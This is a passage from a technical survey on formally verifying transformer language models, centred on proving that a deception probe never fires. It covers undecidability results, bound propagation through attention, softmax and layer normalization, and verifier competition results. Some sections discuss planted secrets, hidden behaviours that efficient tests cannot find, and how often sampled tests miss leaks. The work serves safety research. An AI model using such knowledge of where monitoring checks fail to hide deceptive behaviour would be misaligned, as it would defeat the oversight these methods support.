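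All this concerns a model that reads a prompt once, but a decoder that writes a reply can also use its own text as working memory. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that decoders with unlimited intermediate steps can simulate any computer program, and *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) extends this to softmax attention. It is therefore undecidable whether the probe ever fires in a reply of unlimited length, even for a single prompt, because this can amount to deciding whether a program ever halts.

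Some restricted decoders are easy to verify. Suppose a model has one attention head, the last token is fixed, and a linear probe reads the result. Let s_j be token j's attention score and u_j the probe's reading of token j's contribution. The probe's score is b plus the average of the u_j, weighted by exp(s_j). Multiplying by the sum of the weights, which is positive, shows that the score exceeds c exactly when

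Σ_j exp(s_j)·(u_j + b − c) > 0.

Each term depends on only one token, so a verifier can choose the worst token at each position separately. For a template with ten synonyms at each of 20 positions, the verifier calculates 200 terms instead of running 10^20 prompts.

If another layer comes first, each term may depend on all the earlier tokens, and the choices interact. Feng and Stiller show that the problem stays polynomial if the earlier layers attend only to short windows of preceding tokens and no feed-forward network follows the final head. The running time grows roughly as the vocabulary size raised to a multiple of the window length. With two layers that each attend to all preceding tokens, certification is co-NP-complete, even with one head per layer.

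### What undecidability does and does not rule out

The undecidability of verification for transformers only means that no single program answers correctly for every model in a class. A verifier that proves a property of one model and returns "unknown" for another is consistent with these theorems, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange say explicitly that their result leaves room for incomplete methods.

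Deployed models also have a limited context window and a fixed number of bits per number, so they have finitely many possible prompts, and a program could in principle try them all. In practice, there are far too many to try, even among 20-token prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that only observes a model's answers must, in the worst case, try every prompt in the set, so a verifier has to use the weights to do better.

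Worst-case hardness is a more serious obstacle, though it may not describe trained networks, because the proofs rely on networks built to encode a puzzle. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, yet tools can settle every query about the small classifiers in safeNLP. The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues needs transformers that check enormous counters. In their simplest example, the text must count upwards in binary, and at each separator the transformer looks back to the previous one to check that the number has grown by one. With 40-bit numbers, the shortest text it accepts contains about a trillion numbers, too many for any real prompt. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such counters and might be easier to verify.

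However, nobody has shown that training avoids the hard cases. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, small softmax models learned to recognize texts in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Their accuracy was at least 99% on texts of up to 500 letters and at least 94% on texts up to twice as long. Training can evidently produce something close to the polynomial counting that the undecidability proof depends on.

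Under cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours cannot be found by any efficient test.

In practice, developers have to choose among three methods. Branch and bound is sound and complete but slow. Bound propagation without splitting is sound but often returns "unknown". Testing on a sample of prompts is fast but unsound.

Feng and Stiller measured how much such tests can miss. They planted secrets in models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts. In 30 cases, a model leaked its secret on at least one prompt. A random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of these cases. If only one prompt triggers a leak, the sample misses it 94% of the time.

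For a deception probe, giving up completeness seems the best choice. An "unknown" result leaves the developer no worse off, while a false "proved" could lead them to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

### A reduction to weighted automata

Another approach is to replace the transformer with a simpler machine that theorists already know how to analyze. Agarwal and colleagues proposed this in October 2026, using weighted automata. A weighted automaton with r states has an r-by-r matrix M_t for each token t, a starting vector ν and a final vector τ. It assigns a text the number

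f(t_1 … t_n) = ν·M_(t_1)·…·M_(t_n)·τ.

The reduction first rewrites attention as a running calculation. The machine reads one token at a time and keeps two totals, the sum of the attention weights and the weighted sum of the tokens' contributions. Dividing the second total by the first at the end gives the attention output. The published formulas keep a running average instead, so their final division by the total weight should be omitted. The weights depend on the last token's query, so the machine needs the last token before it starts.

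The next step is to build a table with a row for every beginning p and a column for every ending s, each up to θ tokens long. Each entry is the model's output on p followed by s. If the table has rank r, an automaton with r states reproduces the model exactly on all texts of up to θ tokens. If the rank is higher than r, the automaton's error is bounded by a multiple of what the rank-r approximation of the table leaves out.

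The guarantee applies to a transformer with one layer and one head, and the computation required grows exponentially with θ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and θ = 2, the table has about 6 × 10^18 entries. Filling it in requires running the model on every text the guarantee covers, so a developer who only wanted the highest score could read it from the table without building the automaton. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the method on real transformers because it requires too much computation.

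They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton's. No finite sample can separate distances just below ε from distances just above it, so the test cannot meet its stated guarantee of accepting every distance below ε and rejecting every distance above it. Even if the test correctly found the distributions close, the model could still fail on rare occasions. If the differences in probability, summed over all texts, were less than 0.01, the model could still produce a forbidden reply almost once in 200 times when the automaton never does.

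Even with an exact automaton, some questions would remain undecidable. An algorithm can decide whether two weighted automata assign the same number to every text. But no algorithm can decide in general whether any text scores above a threshold, which is what we need to know about a probe. This is true even for probabilistic automata, a special case that Bollig covers. The question is decidable for texts of bounded length, but with one layer, one head and a fixed last token, Feng and Stiller's method already answers it in polynomial time without an automaton.

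## Computing bounds on hidden states through attention layers

Feng and Stiller's fast exact method for a single attention head does not extend to large language models, because they have many heads in dozens of layers. A sound verifier can still use bound propagation to try to prove that the probe's score is at most c.

### Intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes

Tracking a separate interval for each number takes the least computation, but it gave the weakest bound in the two-neuron example. The verifier finds the width of a weighted sum's interval by multiplying each input interval's width by the absolute value of its weight and adding the results. If a layer has 4,096 inputs with equally wide intervals, and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.02, each output interval is about 82 times as wide as an input interval. The output would vary that much only if every input took its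 worst-case value at the same time, which rarely happens.

Linear bounds keep track of how values move together. The best-known method, CROWN, works backwards. The probe's score is exactly linear in the hidden state at its own layer. The verifier replaces each entry of that hidden state by a linear bound in terms of the values one operation earlier. For an upper limit on the score, entries with positive coefficients get their upper bounds and entries with negative coefficients get their lower bounds. The verifier repeats this substitution until only the input x is left:

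w·h(x) + b ≤ A·x + B for every x in the region.

If the region contains every x within ε of x₀ in each entry, the score is at most

A·x₀ + B + ε·(|A_1| + … + |A_n|).

Effects that cancel between layers have already cancelled inside A, so the verifier takes absolute values only once, at the end, rather than at every layer as it does with intervals. This takes more computation, because the verifier needs to know the range of a nonlinear operation's inputs to choose bounds for it, and so must run the backward calculation for intermediate values as well.

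A zonotope keeps the same kind of information in shared symbols. Each value is a constant plus multiples of symbols that range from −1 to 1, for example x = 1 + 0.1·a. *PaRoT* (2020) explains that weighted sums add no error to a zonotope, though they can take much more computation than with intervals. Nonlinear operations add error. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* notes that some need new symbols, so the number of symbols grows as the calculation moves through the network.

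### One attention head with numbers

An attention score is the dot product of a query vector q from the attending token and a key vector k from the token it attends to, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. Both vectors depend on the input, so the score contains products of two uncertain numbers, which image classifiers built from ReLU layers do not have.

Take a head with 64 dimensions and two tokens, whose keys are k and k′. Suppose every coordinate of q, k and k′ is within 0.1 of 1. Each product q_i·k_i then lies between 0.81 and 1.21, and since √64 = 8, intervals put each score between

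64·0.81/8 = 6.48 and 64·1.21/8 = 9.68.

The two scores may therefore differ by up to 3.2 in either direction. With two tokens, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + exp(s_2 − s_1)), so it may lie anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.96, which barely constrains where the head is attending.

This range is too wide because both scores use the same query. For one score to reach 9.68, every query coordinate must be 1.1, and for the other to fall to 6.48, every query coordinate must be 0.9. The difference is really

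s_1 − s_2 = Σ_i q_i·(k_i − k′_i)/8,

which is at most 64·1.1·0.2/8 = 1.76. The true range of the weight is therefore about 0.15 to 0.85.

Linear bounds can recover this if the verifier has a good linear bound for a product. Let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives

x·y ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

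The same argument applied to (x − l_x)·(u_y − y) gives

x·y ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, used these two planes in what they describe as the first verification method for transformers, and proved that no other plane has a smaller average gap to the product. In the example, the upper plane for q_i·k_i minus the lower plane for q_i·k′_i is

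0.2·q_i + 0.9·(k_i − k′_i) − 0.18 ≤ 0.22.

Adding up 64 of these and dividing by 8 gives 1.76, which is exactly right. The result is less good if the query coordinates range from −0.1 to 0.1 instead:

| Method | Largest score difference, queries near 1 | Largest score difference, queries near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3.20 | 1.76 |
| Planes used by Shi and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.48 |
| Zonotope | 1.76 | 0.16 |
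| True maximum | 1.76 | 0.16 |

With queries near 0, the planes remove four fifths of the excess but still give three times the true value. The zonotope is exact in both cases. If q_i = 1 + 0.1·a and k_i = 1 + 0.1·b, the product is 1 + 0.1·a + 0.1·b + 0.01·a·b. The verifier replaces a·b with a new symbol, and the term 0.1·a cancels when it subtracts the second score. But the zonotope does worse on a single score, giving a minimum of 6.32 instead of 6.48. This is because replacing a·b discards the fact that it is 1 when a and b are both −1. Polynomial zonotopes keep the term a·b, and *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes that they are exact for products as well as sums.

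### Softmax

Softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, exponentiates every score and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials. Shi and colleagues bound these steps separately. The exponential curves upwards, so the line joining its endpoints over a score's range bounds it from above, and any tangent bounds it from below. The reciprocal of the sum is bounded in the same way, and the last step multiplies the exponential by this reciprocal, which requires bounding another product. Since the sum is a denominator, its lower bound must stay positive. When a score's range is wide, the verifier therefore has to draw the tangent to the exponential near the low end of the range, and this tangent fits the rest of the curve poorly.

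Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, replace the chain of linear bounds by curved bounds on the whole function. Let x_j = s_j − s_1, and let p be the weight on the first token. Its logarithm is

r = −ln(1 + Σ_(j≥2) exp(x_j)).

Let p_min be the weight when every x_j is at its upper limit, and p_max the weight when every x_j is at its lower limit. Since p = exp(r), the straight line joining the endpoints of the exponential gives

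p ≤ p_min + (p_max − p_min)·(r − ln p_min)/(ln p_max − ln p_min).

For a lower bound, they replace each exponential in the denominator by the line C_j joining its endpoints:

p ≥ exp(s_1)/Σ_j C_j(s_j).

With two tokens, a tighter lower bound is p ≥ p_min^λ·p_max^(1−λ), where λ is the fraction of the way x_2 has moved from its lower limit to its upper limit. The upper bounds are concave and the lower bounds are convex, so any tangent plane to them is also a valid bound that a verifier can use in the backward calculation.

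In the 64-dimensional head with queries near 1, the weight is exactly 0.5 when the two scores are equal. The methods give these limits at that point:

| Bound on softmax | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bound at each step | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Curved bounds on the sum and its reciprocal | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Curved bounds through the logarithm | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The step-by-step upper bound of 0.88 is looser than the constant bound of 0.85, which holds for any scores. In tests on synthetic scores, Wei and colleagues found that for weights that tend to be small, the average gap of the step-by-step upper bound was at least ten times that of the constant bound. This matters for language models because most of the weights in a long prompt have to be small.

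Bounding the weights one by one also ignores that they sum to 1. Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and any two scores differ by at most 1.76. Each weight can then be as high as 0.23 or as low as 0.009. If every token contributes the value 1, the head's output is exactly 1, but separate limits on the weights allow anything from 0.18 to 4.7. Wei and colleagues credit the work on DeepT, a 2021 verifier based on zonotopes, with recognizing the benefit of requiring the weights to sum to 1, which Shi and colleagues had not done. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) expresses all the weights in the same symbols, so the bound on the difference between two weights accounts for one rising as the other falls. It states that no earlier method handled softmax soundly for whole sets of inputs, but DeepT had already done so.

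Another option is to build the model without softmax. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, use sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold from the scores and sets negative results to zero. With two tokens, the first token's weight is (1 + s_1 − s_2)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. This function is piecewise linear, so an optimizer can represent it exactly and find the smallest change to the input that alters the answer. The products of queries and keys remain, so each verification problem is a quadratic optimization problem with binary variables. Liao and colleagues tested the method on models that warn drivers when they drift out of their lane. The transformers tended to be less robust than ordinary feed-forward networks of similar size, although they were generally more accurate.

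### Layer normalization

Transformers also rescale hidden states with layer normalization, which turns each entry h_i into

g_i·(h_i − μ)/σ + b_i,

where μ is the mean of the entries, σ is their standard deviation with a small constant added under the square root, and g_i and b_i are learned. To find a lower limit for σ, the verifier needs lower limits for the squares (h_i − μ)². If h_i − μ may be positive or negative, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. When this is true of many entries, the lower limit for σ is close to zero and the result of the division may be enormous.

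Suppose every h_i − μ ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 and the small constant is 0.00001. The lower bound on σ is then about 0.003, and the upper bound on (h_i − μ)/σ is about 470. The actual ratio cannot exceed √(d − 1), or about 64 for a hidden state with 4,096 entries, and it is usually around 1.

Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by training classifiers without the division. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, this lowered a one-layer model's accuracy from 91.7% to 91.5%. With the division, the nearest replacement word that changed the model's answer was 15.4 units away on average, but they could certify that the answer would stay the same only up to a distance of 0.019, about 0.1% of that. Without the division, the nearest such word was 1.005 units away on average, and they could certify up to 0.483, or 48% of that distance.

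Liao and colleagues also leave out the division, as does the most recent work described below. A developer who wants to certify an existing language model can't leave it out, because that would change every later hidden state. The published results for transformers therefore probably make language models look easier to verify than they are.

### How looseness grows with depth

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of depth on sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, four attention heads and 256-entry hidden states. They searched for the largest distance they could move one word's vector in a sentence and still prove that the answer stays the same. They also tried every word in the vocabulary at that position to find the closest one that changes the answer. The table gives averages over ten test sentences for each model, using Euclidean distance. SST is a dataset of film reviews.

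| Dataset and layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 3.1 × 10^−4 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2 × 10^−7 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1 × 10^−10 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 2.7 × 10^−4 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 3.8 × 10^−7 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 6.7 × 10^−10 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

With interval bounds, each extra layer shrinks the certified distance by a factor of several hundred or more. Linear bounds lose much less, but the certified distance still falls with every layer, while the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer stays almost the same. The models are therefore probably about equally robust, and the fall comes mostly from the bounds. For the three-layer Yelp model, the certified distance could be up to 15 times too small, or less if some vector that isn't a word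 changes the answer at a shorter distance.

Shi and colleagues attribute part of this growth to carrying linear bounds forward, which multiplies the gap between the upper and lower bounds by the absolute values of each layer's weights. A backward calculation multiplies by the weights themselves, so positive and negative terms can cancel. But a fully backward calculation is slow for attention because every position depends on every other. They therefore calculate forward through attention and backward through everything else. On a smaller Yelp model, the fully forward method certified 0.599 in 12 seconds, the fully backward method 0.947 in 140 seconds, and the combination 0.946 in 26 seconds.

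Products make the growth worse because the average gap between the planes above is the product of the two half-widths. If x and y both become twice as uncertain, the gap becomes four times as large. Looser bounds in one layer therefore cause disproportionately looser bounds in the next. The uncertainty also spreads between tokens. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that changing one word affects every position from the second layer on. When Shi and colleagues perturbed two words instead of one, the certified distance for the three-layer Yelp model fell by about half, to 0.035, though the two-word test used shorter sentences.

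For a probe, what counts is the number of layers between the input region and the layer it reads. A predicate at layer 2 or 3 is about as deep as these experiments. The multi-layer deception probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues describe would read layers between 10 and 29 of a 32-layer model. The certified distance in the Yelp models fell by factors of 3.2 and 2.1 per added layer. In the models that Huang and colleagues trained with the same set-up, the fixed planes gave factors of only 1.2 to 1.6. The table extends two of these rates to greater depths:

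| Layer the probe reads | Certified distance relative to layer 1, if it shrinks by 1.2 per layer | The same, if it halves per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/1.4 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 1/500 |
| 16 | 1/15 | 1/33,000 |
| 29 | 1/165 | 1/270 million |

These numbers show that how deep into a model verification can reach depends heavily on the rate. At the slower rate, verifying a probe in the middle of the model looks difficult but possible. If the distance halves with each layer, only the early layers seem within reach, and these may not yet contain anything like deception. The numbers are not forecasts, because large pretrained models differ in many ways from three-layer classifiers.

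Decoder-only language models are easier to bound than these classifiers in one respect, because changing a token cannot affect the hidden states of earlier tokens. If only the last token of the prompt varies, the keys and contributions of all earlier tokens are fixed in every layer, so only products involving the last token's own key or contribution need a relaxation. Softmax and layer normalization are still as hard to bound, and a region in which only the last token varies covers very few prompts.

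### Tighter bounds and their cost

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which extends zonotopes to regions defined by Euclidean distance or by the sum of absolute changes. Bonaert and colleagues report certified distances 28 times larger on average than the best previous method. They were also the first to certify transformers on long texts in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Huang and colleagues say that DeepT is much faster than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but not tighter. If so, the factor of 28 probably depends on which version of the older method DeepT is compared with.

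Wei and colleagues tested their softmax bounds on three image classifiers with attention layers. On the largest, the share of images they could certify against pixel changes of up to 5/256 rose from 13% to 41%. On an SST transformer the gain was at most about two percentage points, so softmax may not have been the main source of looseness there. The tangent planes come from formulas, so they should add little time. Using the curved bounds directly requires solving an optimization program. When Wei and colleagues did this for groups of small networks without attention, the time per image rose from 11 to 92 seconds. They attribute part of the increase to their general-purpose solver.

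A verifier can also split ranges into cases. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) presents GenBaB, which extends branch and bound from ReLUs to arbitrary nonlinear operations. GenBaB uses a rule to choose which neuron to split and computes good splitting points in advance. Unlike a ReLU, an exponential never becomes linear after a split, so each split only tightens the bounds.

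In the two-token head, if the second score exceeds the first by 0.88, the true weight on the first token is 0.29, and the curved bounds through the logarithm put it between 0.23 and 0.42. Splitting the score difference at zero narrows this to between 0.27 and 0.35. Splitting the products takes far more computation. Halving the range of every query coordinate would halve the average gap in the scores but create 2^64 cases for one head, so a verifier for a large model would have to choose its splits very carefully.

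Two papers from 2026 look for better planes instead. The planes that Shi and colleagues use touch the product along two edges of the box of possible values, and another pair touches it along the other two edges. Huang and colleagues point out that any mixture of the two pairs is also valid and has the same average gap. However, whether a proof succeeds depends on the gap at the worst input, which varies with the mixture. In the example with queries near 0, an equal mixture gives the exact score difference of 0.16, while either pair alone gives 0.48. With queries near 1, Shi and colleagues' planes give the correct minimum of 6.48 for a single score, while the equal mixture gives 6.32.

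No fixed choice is best everywhere, so Huang and colleagues tune the mixture for every product by gradient descent. They write in their introduction that the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that the method increases the certified distance in most cases, with average gains between 0.3% and 10%. For a three-layer model, one query took up to 100 seconds instead of up to 21.

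Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrive at the same mixtures by another route. The lower of two upper planes U and U′ is always a valid bound, and they write it as

min(U, U′) = U − ReLU(U − U′).

Replacing ReLU(z) with the lower bound α·z, where α is between 0 and 1, gives (1 − α)·U + α·U′, a mixture of the two planes. The verifier can then choose α with techniques developed for ordinary ReLU networks. One version uses a quick rule that compares how far U − U′ can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. Under the published formula, these distances are always equal, so this version's gains must come from how the program breaks ties or calculates the ranges. The other version optimizes α, as Huang and colleagues do.

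Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 tests on classifiers with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer pretrained model. With one layer, neither version gained much over the planes of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, the optimized version certified distances up to 3.6 times as large, but the average time rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes on SST and from 8 seconds to 11 minutes on Yelp. They also combined their method with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues on a three-layer SST model, at a fixed distance. The proved lower limit on the gap between the two answers' scores improved by 1.2% with the softmax bounds, 0.5% with optimized planes and 1.6% with both.

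| Method | Tested on | Improvement over earlier linear bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax bounds (Wei and colleagues) | Image classifiers with attention | 10 to 42 more percentage points certified | Not reported |
| Softmax bounds (Wei and colleagues) | One SST transformer | 0 to 2 more percentage points certified | Not reported |
| Tuned mixtures (Huang and colleagues) | 1 to 3 layers | Average distance 0.3% to 10% larger | Up to 100 s instead of 21 s |
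| Quick rule (Liu and colleagues) | 1 to 6 layers, TinyBERT | Distance up to 1.8 times as large with 6 layers, sometimes smaller | 1.1 to 1.7 times as long |
| Optimized mixtures (Liu and colleagues) | 1 to 6 layers, TinyBERT | Distance up to 3.6 times as large with 6 layers | 34 to 97 times as long |

The figures from Liu and colleagues are the best individual cases, while those from Huang and colleagues are averages, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller than it looks. Both methods help more on deeper models, which is encouraging because the bounds are loosest there. But if the certified distance halves with each layer, even a 3.6-fold gain offsets the loss from fewer than two layers.

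## The size of the models that verifiers can handle

Most of the transformers in the previous section had three layers or fewer, and researchers often trained them to test a verification method. The annual competition is a better guide to what verifiers can do, because the organisers run every tool on the same queries. The networks in its transformer benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion. Researchers have proved statements about single components of GPT-2, but those who tried to verify several of its layers together replaced one step of the proof with an estimate.

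### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each team chose either a machine with many processor cores or one of two machines with a graphics card, the larger of which had 24 gigabytes of memory. Each benchmark's proposer set a time limit for every query, usually so that the whole benchmark would take at most six hours. The main track contained 3,373 queries from the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the teams voted for. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportion of that, so a benchmark with 12 queries counted as much as one with 1,080.

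α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and settled 94% of the queries. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and 92%, and PyRAT third with 1,814 points and 79%. The competition has grown quickly. A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won then too.

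The transformer benchmark, from 2023, consists of two vision transformers, which cut a small colour photograph into square patches and treat each patch as a token. One has two layers and uses 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately made both models shallow and narrow. It also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which after training only multiplies and shifts values by fixed numbers and so needs no relaxation. The models classify about 60% of test images correctly. For each query, a tool has 100 seconds to determine whether the model's answer stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 1/255.

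The team removed nearly all images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and those that basic CROWN could easily prove. Of the 200 remaining queries, α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. The share proved would be different on the full set of images, since the team removed the easiest proofs.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. I would not rely on that result, because the benchmark has almost no known counterexamples, so a program that answered "proved" to every query would get the same score. ACT also settled only 6 of 180 queries about fully connected image classifiers, which are simpler networks, while α,β-CROWN settled 152. It gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The best-supported figure is therefore 123 of 200.

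### Why parameter counts mislead

The same competition includes VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which is more than GPT-2 has. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16. The table compares five benchmarks. "Free inputs" is the number of input values that may vary.

| Network | Parameters | Free inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN settled | Vibecheck settled | PyRAT settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
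| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |

PyRAT settled most of the queries about the largest network, VGG16, but only a tenth of those about the smallest, the drone network. The drone queries cover wide ring-shaped regions of the drone's possible states, whereas some of the VGG16 queries let only a single pixel vary.

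A small region makes verification easier because it leaves fewer neurons undetermined, meaning that their input could be positive or negative. Only these neurons need a relaxation or a split, since the others are linear over the region. A network with millions of parameters but only a few undetermined neurons is therefore nearly linear there. Depth makes verification harder because the ranges of the neurons' inputs widen from layer to layer, so more neurons are undetermined in later layers.

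The number of undetermined neurons can change even when the function doesn't. Suppose z lies between 1 and 3. Then ReLU(z) is simply z, and there is nothing to relax. But over this range z is also equal to

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

and both of these neurons are undetermined. If a verifier compares this expression with z, the true difference is always 0, but the best linear relaxation allows up to 0.5. A benchmark called Relusplitter does something similar to whole networks. It rewrites them so that they compute the same function with more undetermined neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 queries in this benchmark, but PyRAT settled 94 and SuperSimple, which never splits cases, only 52.

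The image generators are large but have only five free inputs: the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. A verifier can cut each input's range into ten pieces and check the resulting 100,000 boxes, and its bounds get tighter as the boxes shrink. This doesn't work for images with 3,072 free values, where just cutting each range in half gives about 10^925 boxes.

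Keeping the number of free inputs small doesn't help much with language models. Suppose a region lets the vector at each of five positions in a prompt vary along the line between two synonyms. It has five free inputs but contains only 2^5 = 32 real prompts, and running the model 32 times would test them all. A region needs many free inputs before a proof covers more text than someone could simply test.

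### Attempts on GPT-2

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first end-to-end verification of a 124-million-parameter transformer. They mainly ask whether an attention head still gives the most weight to the same token when every entry of every token vector may change by up to ε. Softmax preserves the order of the attention scores, so the verifier can skip it and compare the scores directly.

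In the first layer of a model without layer normalization before attention, the difference between two scores is a quadratic function of the input. Writing α_k for the change in entry k as a fraction of ε, so that each α_k lies between −1 and 1, the difference is

c + Σ_k a_k·α_k + Σ_(k,l) H_kl·α_k·α_l,

with H_kl = H_lk. Since α_k² lies between 0 and 1, this is at most

c + Σ_k |a_k| + Σ_k max(0, H_kk) + Σ_(k<l) 2·|H_kl|.

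If the bound is negative for every competing token, the head provably still gives the same token the highest score. GPT-2 normalizes before attention, which adds an error term that the verifier must also bound.

The method revealed a difference between two GPT-2 heads to which interpretability researchers had assigned the same role, attending to an earlier copy of a repeated name. With ε = 0.0005, the method proved that one head kept its preferred token on all 60 test prompts, but it could prove this for the other head on only one prompt. With ε = 0.002, it could not certify either head on any prompt.

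Later layers are harder because the hidden state is no longer a simple function of the input. Zhang and colleagues approximate all the earlier layers together by a linear function:

f(x₀ + v) = f(x₀) + J·v + remainder,

where J is the matrix of derivatives at the original input x₀. A proof needs an upper limit on the remainder over the whole region. They have a formula for such a limit, but in practice they estimate the remainder by sampling and multiply the result by 1.5 for BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters, or by 2 for GPT-2. On a small four-layer test model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proved limit. The proved limit was therefore at least 75 times larger, and using it would probably have ruined most of the results.

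The paper describes all its certified results as sound and reports no counterexample in 450 combinations of an input and an ε. That is encouraging, but the results for several layers rely on a sampled maximum with a safety factor, which is not a bound, so they are not proofs in the sense used here. Even with this estimate, the method is near its limits. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, it certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. The matrix J had 8,192 columns, which corresponds to a prompt of eight tokens at 1,024 entries per token.

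The region is also so small that it contains only one real prompt, because an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is between 3% and 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements about wider regions by analyzing one layer at a time. They study networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that researchers train to imitate part of a language model in a more readable form. For each layer of GPT-2, they collect the hidden states that paraphrases of a sentence produce, draw a box around them, and prove a limit on how far the imitation can differ from the original inside the box. The median query took 1.4 minutes on a laptop. They also verified imitations of components of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2.

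Verifying a single component scales well because the component gets wider as models grow but not deeper. The imitations for GPT-2 have one hidden layer of 24,576 neurons between vectors of 768 entries. Ladner and Althoff work out the relaxation of each neuron first and then multiply the matrices on either side of the hidden layer into a single 768 by 768 matrix, which avoids tracking a set in 24,576 dimensions. This gives the same relaxation and cuts the time and memory by a factor of about 32. But each proof starts from a box in the middle of the model and does not cover attention. Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

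Other researchers are applying zonotopes to the same problem. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses them in a framework for fairness certificates. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT, a way of representing sets of values for verifying large GPT models.

### Splitting a network into parts

One way to handle larger models is to verify each block separately and join the proofs, which is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each block's proof assumes that the block's input lies in one set and guarantees that its output lies in another. If every output set fits inside the next block's input set, the guarantees hold for the whole network. Duong and colleagues, who develop the verifier NeuralSAT, published a compositional method of this kind in 2026, and Ladner and Althoff propose one for language models.

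The main benefit of verifying blocks separately is speed. A backward calculation that bounds every layer of a 32-layer model in terms of the input passes through 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 layers in total. With separate blocks, it passes through 32, and different computers can handle different blocks at the same time. Also, a developer who changes one block has to redo only the proofs that the block affects.

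Composition doesn't tighten loose bounds, though, and can make them looser. Ladner and Althoff use a box for each input set because it is easy to check whether one box contains another, but a box doesn't capture how the entries depend on each other. If we split the two-neuron network from the first section between the hidden state and the probe, and describe the hidden state by a box, the lowest upper bound we can prove on the score is 4 instead of 2. Spending more time on either part wouldn't lower it. The proof would succeed if the description of the hidden state also included the condition h1 + h2 ≤ 2, but in this network, proving that condition is the same as solving the original problem.

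In a deep network, a useful interface would have to be simpler than the final property and still keep the connections that matter. The hidden-layer patterns in the first section did this for an aircraft controller. Nobody has shown how to find such interfaces for the layers of a language model.

Ladner and Althoff draw boxes around hidden states, but they cannot yet use them to connect the proofs for successive blocks. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is about five times too small. They suggest enlarging the next box, retraining the block, or spending more time tightening the bounds. Enlarging a box is easiest, but it also enlarges that block's output, so the next box must grow too. If every box in the 12-block model were five times too small, and each block's output grew in proportion to its input, the last box would have to be 5^11, or about 49 million, times larger. The real factors probably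 differ between layers, but any factor much above one would cause the same problem.

### Training and designing models for verification

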